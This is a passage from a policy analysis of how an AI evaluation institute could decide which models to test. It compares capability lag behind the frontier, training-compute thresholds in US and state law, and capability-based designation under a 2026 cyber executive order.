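CAISI's cost comparison is weaker. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more. But a model that costs more per token can be cheaper to use if it needs fewer tokens, so the filter could have removed a better American competitor. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts. And it used the developers' listed prices, whereas someone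 who downloads DeepSeek's weights pays for hardware and electricity instead. None of this affects the eight-month lag, and the comparison favoured DeepSeek anyway.

### GLM-5.2 and lags that differ by domain

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The gap was about six months overall but only a little over four in cyber. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber, so the cyber gap does not depend on how well the model does mathematics.

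The difference between GLM-5.2's overall and cyber scores could decide whether an institute with a cut-off tests the model at all. If the institute fully evaluates any model less than five months behind the frontier, GLM-5.2 qualifies on its cyber score but not on its overall score. The cyber score should count for more, because hacking is the danger and weaker science scores are no reason to exempt a model.

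The estimated lag differs on other tests. Z.ai claimed that the model was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. Those models came out in April and May, so the lag would be two months at most. On PortBench, however, the model scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on Epoch's index. The trend line reached that score in late September 2025, nearly nine months before GLM-5.2's release, but the first model to exceed it was Gemini 3 Pro in November, seven months before the release. CAISI's estimate of six months uses different benchmarks and compares GLM-5.2 with a named model. CAISI also left ARC-AGI-2 out of the calculation this time, so the six months for GLM-5.2 and the eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro are not strictly comparable and don't establish that Chinese developers narrowed the gap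 by two months in the spring.

### What blurs the line

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models. AISI's leaders pointed out in their November letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release. If American companies typically do so for three months, DeepSeek's model was about 11 months behind the strongest models that already existed in the United States. DeepSeek presumably has unreleased models too, so the gap between the companies could be larger or smaller than either the public lag or this 11-month estimate. The public lag measures how long a capability takes to spread from one released model to another. An institute with access to unreleased models gets more warning than that.

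Some developers now give certain users more access than others. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise allows only approved security customers to use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

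An institute that wants to know what is possible should count models the public cannot use. The US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It was then the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index. CAISI included a restricted model when it compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model from Anthropic. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

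Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. CAISI limited each model to a million weighted tokens per attempt on its hacking puzzles, but an attacker could use more. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI also did not remove the refusals trained into each model, although anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do so. The refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because in a separate check it never refused any of the ten tasks.

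In a proposal reprinted in the newsletter *AI #172*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recommended that developers publish scores at a range of token, cost or time budgets, and that companies consider the budget when deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. This seems right, since even which model leads can depend on the effort setting. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort, but one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62, as Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

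Benchmarks also become less useful once every strong model scores close to 100%, because the remaining differences are mostly noise. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on the SMT mathematics test, 98% to 95%, though it was far behind on every cyber and software benchmark. Scores can approach this ceiling within months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's July table was 57%, and OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 100%.

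Replacing outdated tests can change how models rank. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. Within a week, the firm had revised the index twice, dropping GPQA-Diamond, adding new tests and raising the share of hidden questions from 20% to 45%. Although neither model had changed, both then scored 53, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported.

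Statistical error also makes the lag uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2 points. The trend line passed those scores in early June and early September 2025, so the lag could be anywhere from about seven and a half to nearly eleven months, even if the trend line is exactly right. Since missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one, an institute that sets a cut-off for the lag should compare that cut-off with the short end of the range.

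Uneven abilities are the hardest problem, because more data won't remove them. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported each domain separately, with no combined score. The model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%, a contrast that an average of the two results would have hidden.

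The strongest models are also uneven. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) broke Epoch's index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first on the paper's new benchmark of professional tasks despite being poor at software engineering.

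### The general frontier in November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on item response theory, but Epoch AI estimates a slope for each benchmark as well as a difficulty, because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its staff helped to write it. Google DeepMind's models appear in the ranking, but Epoch runs the index independently.

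Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for models without this training. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, put the best score at about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. A high score doesn't mean a model can do any job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including these two, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

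An institute's workload would also depend on how it defines the frontier. In early August 2025 only GPT-5 had reached 150 points on the index. By mid-August 2026 about 40 models had, so an institute that had fixed its threshold at the 2025 best would have had too many models to evaluate fully a year later. Seventeen models from six companies were then within seven points of the leader. Seven points is about six months of progress at the recent rate but 14 months at the older one, so a remit that defines the frontier by distance from the leader should specify whether that distance is in points or time.

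An institute that tested only the overall leader would have a shorter list, but it would have to test a new model about every seven weeks. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models took the top place. GPT-4 had held it for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months.

Whatever cutoff an institute chooses, the index covers only models that can be tested on its benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. A protein model such as ESM3 has no score, so an institute that chose its models from this list would miss it.

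## Training compute as a filter

Every model uses some amount of compute in training, whether or not it can be tested on a benchmark. An institute could therefore put the protein model ESM3 and a chatbot on the same scale and pick a cut-off. The EU has set such a cut-off for general-purpose models, as have a US president and the legislatures of California and New York.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

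Training compute is attractive as a filter mainly because developers know roughly how much a model will use before they train it, when nobody can test it yet. The EU's notification rule assumes that they know this in advance.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several other advantages. Compute is a single number, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design or training data. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it normally gets a worse model. Cheating a benchmark threshold would be much easier, because the developer could train the model to do badly on that benchmark.

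General ability has also risen with training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts its data, and models that predict better usually do better at other tasks. A high threshold also spares small firms, because they can't afford enough compute to reach it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, and for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about $7 million.

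Some of these advantages disappear for an institute that cannot demand compute figures from developers, many of whom don't publish them. A list that Epoch AI compiled in about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, eight of them without a compute figure. For several others, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An institute that relied on such estimates would be choosing models by their benchmark scores, with some extra error.

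### The calculation for Evo 2

The formula already applied to ESM3 multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter per token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

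Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word, so the formula applies. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens for the largest version:

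*C* ≈ 6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The paper gives the same total. That total leaves out the extra compute needed to train on very long sequences, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be more than four times as large to reach 10²⁵. The table compares Evo 2 with other models, using estimates from Brixi and colleagues, except that the figure for Grok 3 comes from Epoch AI and the figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the formula.

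| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10²² | none |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | 1.0 × 10²³ | 10²³, barely |
| xTrimo | proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| ESM3, largest version | proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | language | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
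| Grok 3 | language | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Whether a model near a threshold counts as above it can be arbitrary. The smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.008 × 10²³ FLOP, just over a threshold of 10²³. If "7 billion" is rounded up from 6.9 billion, the model falls just below it.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Its training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

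### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models" and had a separate threshold for biology. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or could easily be made to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards.

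The order added compute thresholds that developers could check before training, as the EU's law later did. Companies had to report their training plans, weight protections and safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were primarily biological sequences. These thresholds were provisional, and the order told the Commerce Secretary to update them regularly. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, and Heim and Koessler knew of one model estimated to exceed the biological threshold.

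President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month later. Training the larger version took 22 times as much compute as the biological threshold, so the rule would have covered it if a non-profit counted as a "company".

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which builds its scope from four definitions:

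- A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.
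- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These reports do not have to include training compute, although it determines whether the law applies.

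The California Department of Technology must recommend in a yearly report, first due by 1 January 2027, whether to change the last three definitions, but it cannot change them itself. A California State Assembly analysis shows that this report replaced a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definitions. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue do well on those criteria and capability tests do badly, so the criteria favour keeping something like the present rule.

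The legislature knew that the rule was incomplete. It found in the Act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed adding independent safety testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns in November 2026. If these proposals were adopted, mistakes in the definition would harm developers and the public much more than they do under a law about disclosure.

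New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As the legislature first passed it, a frontier model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments also replaced a test of a developer's compute spending with California's $500 million revenue test and gave rule-making power to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

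No federal law has overridden these state laws, although an executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and the bipartisan bills in Congress have not passed.

Evo 2 is outside both state laws because its training used about 2.3% of the compute at which they apply. Even if it had used enough, a court might not consider a DNA model general enough to be a foundation model.

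### What a first filter misses

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute only as a first filter. More compute tends to mean better predictions, which tend to mean more capability, which tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They therefore want a compute threshold to trigger cheap measures, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results to determine what the developer must do next. American environmental regulators similarly do a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

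Using a compute threshold to choose which models to test is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because they will be cleared after testing, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because models below it are never tested.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. According to Epoch AI's check of its own estimates, Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but its benchmark scores were typical of a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

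Better algorithms also make it unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall. To keep catching equally dangerous models, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. But a lower threshold would cover more and more small developers, so keeping the workload steady would mean raising it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma, and I see no threshold that would meet both goals.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In January 2025 DeepSeek reported fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on answers from its much larger R1. The student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 47% for the same model trained directly with reinforcement learning. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests counting the teacher's compute as well, since a company could otherwise train a large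 model and release only a small copy that the law doesn't cover. New York's original bill similarly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, Mondaq reported, but the clause seems to have been dropped when the state adopted California's definition. Counting the teacher's compute works when one company owns both models, but if the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used.

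A model can also do better by working on a problem for longer at run time, after training. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford found that, for OpenAI's reasoning models, matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that ratio holds, much of the future improvement will come from run-time compute, which training thresholds don't count. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But users have to pay for run-time compute every time they run a model, so this gap in the thresholds helps a hostile state more than a lone amateur.

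**Further training.** Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total compute. They recommended counting only the main run and leaving a safety margin of about a factor of ten. That advice is now out of date, because companies have since moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI believes that, as a result, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was the world's leading model in August 2025 but did not meet California's definition of a "frontier model". Both estimates are rough, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so this situation may have been temporary.

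California's law does count further training, but this creates a different problem when one company modifies another's model. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the original had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Airbnb might legally become a large frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose the training compute.

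**Small specialised models.** Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. Brixi and colleagues deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. Adding them back could make the model considerably more dangerous with hardly any change in compute.

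The first four problems mostly make the threshold less precise for general-purpose models, and lowering it would reduce these problems. But a threshold low enough to include biological models would also include hundreds of ordinary language models.

### How many models each threshold catches

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of released models above each threshold. It projects the world's supply of AI compute, assumes that 30–40% of it will go into training released models, and divides that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

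| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030.

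Both forecasts count only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. This excludes few models near the frontier but many at lower levels of compute. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and considered only 156 of them notable. Both forecasts also predate GPT-5, and the true numbers could be lower than forecast if companies keep putting compute into reasoning instead of larger base models.

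Even 165 models is a manageable number to monitor, but it is far too many for an institute such as AISI to evaluate fully. AISI tested a little over 30 systems in its first two years.

### Proposed repairs

A regulator could keep the number of covered models steady by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that, every three months, it could cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, close to AISI's past rate of testing.

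However, a single company can move the threshold for everyone. At the start of 2025, the largest model on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁴. After Grok 3 came out in February, the threshold would have jumped to 4.6 × 10²⁵ in April. A new model with the compute of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed testing in March but not in April, though it would have been no safer. The EU's rising standard for "most advanced" models has the same drawback.

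Separate thresholds for different kinds of data address the biological gap more directly. The old federal threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover the larger Evo 2 and the largest ESM3, but would almost certainly miss the smaller, downloadable ESM3. By Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²³ FLOP cost about $70,000 in 2024, so many university laboratories could afford to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would cover still more of them. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because there is little research on how the abilities of biological models grow with compute.

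The word "primarily" leaves another gap. If a company trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and devotes a tenth of that to viral genomes, that tenth is 50 times the biological threshold. The model is still exempt, because most of its data is ordinary text and its total compute is below 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying the biological threshold to just the compute used on biological data would close this gap. For monitoring, an institute could go further and ask what sequences a model was trained on, regardless of compute.

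A rule can also apply to companies instead of models. California and New York do this in part, since their heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as compute. Curl would go a little further by limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. A rule based only on companies would avoid most of the problems with distillation and further training, because it would cover everything a company builds, including small models and unreleased ones. An institute could use such a rule to decide which developers to speak to every month.

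Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would be exempt. So would most universities and non-profits that build biological models. The Arc Institute, for example, gives Evo 2 away, so no revenue threshold would cover it.

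## Designating models by tested capability

Training compute and revenue are only indirect signs of what an evaluation institute wants to know, which is whether a model can do something dangerous. The alternative is to test the model and add it to the list if it reaches a danger level. In symbols, the rule covers a model if

*S* ≥ *T*

where *S* is the model's score on a test of one dangerous ability, such as hacking, and *T* is the score at which officials start to worry.

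Under this rule, a small model distilled from a large one gets its own score, regardless of how much compute the teacher used. A model also stays on the list when a better one comes out, as long as nobody raises *T*. But someone has to test a model before the rule can apply to it. The United States adopted a voluntary rule of this kind, covering only hacking, in June 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

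In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. OpenAI also announced a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Until then the Trump administration had concentrated on removing rules for AI developers. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, credits the two models with changing the administration's approach.

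Officials argued for months about how far the order should go. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, but the final version allows 30. President Trump signed it on 2 June, the same day Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 200 organisations.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

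1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". NIST has only a consulting role.
2. Officials choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, even while the model is still under development.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
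5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives the final decision to the director of the NSA, but its wording is slightly unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model or does both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the decision to include judging each model.

Designation also helps defenders. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. With these models, they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers have equally capable ones. But A&O Shearman points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

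The period lasts at most 30 days and comes before the release to partners, not the public release. That is long enough to run an existing test, but not to design a new one for an unfamiliar model. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

The order also prevents officials from using this section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but it leaves their other powers alone. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes this clause as an explicit prohibition, which is too broad. That same month, the government used one of its other powers, an export-control order, to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, as *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows that declining does not guarantee an undisturbed release.

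### The August framework and its critics

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it, amid allegations that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

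Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from press reports. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. A/B testing means giving different versions of a product to different users and comparing the results, so some users might get a new version before the NSA does, depending on the details.

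The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* noted that, according to people familiar with the framework who spoke to Politico, it also covers only American developers' top products and not their cheaper ones. If those reports are right, officials choose which models to test first by price, the developer's nationality and form of release, and only then by capability. That keeps the workload small, but cheaper models catch up quickly. By August 2025, even the smallest version of GPT-5 outscored GPT-4, the best model of 2023. If officials exempt cheaper products, they would need to check regularly that those products are still below the threshold.

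On 3 August five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials to ask for a public framework with a sound technical basis. They asked how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese ones.

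There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, partly because secret tests are harder to train for. A published set of hacking tasks would also show attackers what to practise on, and Hickok accepts that it could reveal which exploits the government can and can't detect. Semafor's columnist adds that the point of the scheme is to give the government a head start in offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway.

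None of this justifies hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how to appeal. The senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, so they had already accepted some secrecy. The threshold is harder to publish usefully, because developers cannot interpret it without seeing the tests. Hickok thinks even some developers may not learn the details, because they lack security clearances. If the threshold is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials have changed it or applied it equally to two companies. CAISI has published its scoring method, so critics can at least dispute the weights.

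Business Standard reported that on 29 September Trump signed another order, which directed agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The NSA could not use such a definition to determine which models can hack. The definition could matter more for CAISSI, which has the new term in its name. Protein models might fall outside CAISSI's remit if the definition required broad abilities, but the remit would stay the same if the new term only replaced the old one.

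### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

The main difficulty with a capability rule is that it is circular, because an institute has to test a model to find out whether to test it. The rule would be unworkable if a full evaluation were the only available test. But the institute needs only a rough estimate of *p*, the probability that a model has an unnoticed dangerous capability, to decide whether a full evaluation is worthwhile.

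**Asking developers.** The developer is usually the first to test a model, so it may know about a danger months before anyone else. Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to come forward. OpenAI and Anthropic can easily ask the NSA about every major model. A start-up cannot compare its model with a secret threshold and might not realise it ought to ask, and a hostile developer would not ask.

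De Mooy proposes a public screen followed by classified tests. Export controls have worked somewhat like this for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered the rules, but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI screen could use compute or a list of capabilities, such as automated hacking. A compute screen would have the same faults as compute thresholds, including missing small biological models. A list of capabilities would be better, although developers would have to test for them honestly.

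An institute can also start with companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. The institute would then know which developers to ask about the next model before it knew anything about the model itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would create a public federal registry of large frontier developers, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Neither idea helps much with a dangerous model from a small laboratory, and Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems from their proposal.

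An institute could run a short automated test on every model it can access. The table compares a strict screen, which flags few models, with a loose one. Its numbers are invented and assume that 100 new models come out in a year, four of which are dangerous.

| | Strict screen | Loose screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models flagged | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless models flagged | 10% | 30% |
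| Full evaluations per year | about 13 | about 33 |
| Dangerous models missed | one every 2.5 years | one every 25 years |

At its past rate of about 15 systems a year, AISI could use only the strict screen. Doubling its capacity would cut misses by a factor of ten, which is a strong argument for funding staff who can do full evaluations.

The 90% and 99% figures are doubtful. Nobody can measure how many dangerous models a screen misses without fully evaluating some of the models it cleared, so an institute should fully evaluate a few of those each year, chosen at random. A screen may also miss a dangerous model because a short test gives it too few tokens or because the model refuses tasks it could do. And an institute can't screen an unreleased model unless the developer provides access.

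**Learning from predecessors.** If a developer's last model came close to the danger level, its next one deserves a test. Applying this rule takes almost no effort and doesn't require the developer's cooperation. GPT-5.5's 41% on ExploitBench was ample reason to test OpenAI's next model, but it was little help in predicting that GPT-6 Astra would reach 100%. An institute can therefore use a predecessor's results to decide when to test, but not as a substitute for testing. This method also misses a developer's first model and any old model that someone has fine-tuned for a new purpose.

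These methods work best together because each catches some models that the others miss. All three would probably flag a large company's new chatbot. They are most likely to miss a small developer's first release in a field without an inexpensive test, such as much of biology.

### A model that is bad at hacking

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on virology papers and laboratory records and calls the result Hazel. On invented scales where 100 is the danger level, Hazel scores 60 for hacking and 130 for biology. The company asks the NSA whether Hazel is a covered frontier model. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the NSA says it is not. The government gets no early access under the framework, and the company can release Hazel the same day.

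Averaging the two scores would not help, because the average is 95, still below the danger level. The rule has to treat each domain separately and cover a model if

*S*ᵢ ≥ *T*ᵢ for at least one domain *i*

Executive Order 14409 applies this rule to a single domain. Adding domains requires new kinds of tests and produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the errors are independent, four tests together will flag about 19% of them (1 − 0.95⁴).

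Among today's leading general-purpose models, a cyber test probably misses few dangerous ones, because a model that is very good at biology is usually good at programming too. This limitation matters more for models like Hazel, because training on virology raises a model's biology score but leaves its cyber score roughly unchanged. It matters most for specialised biological models such as ESM3, which can't write code and so would fall below any hacking threshold.

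An institute has practical reasons to start with hacking. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so the institute can run hundreds of attempts overnight, whereas a good test of biological uplift needs human volunteers. A month's warning is also more useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can fix many software flaws in that time, while a month is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

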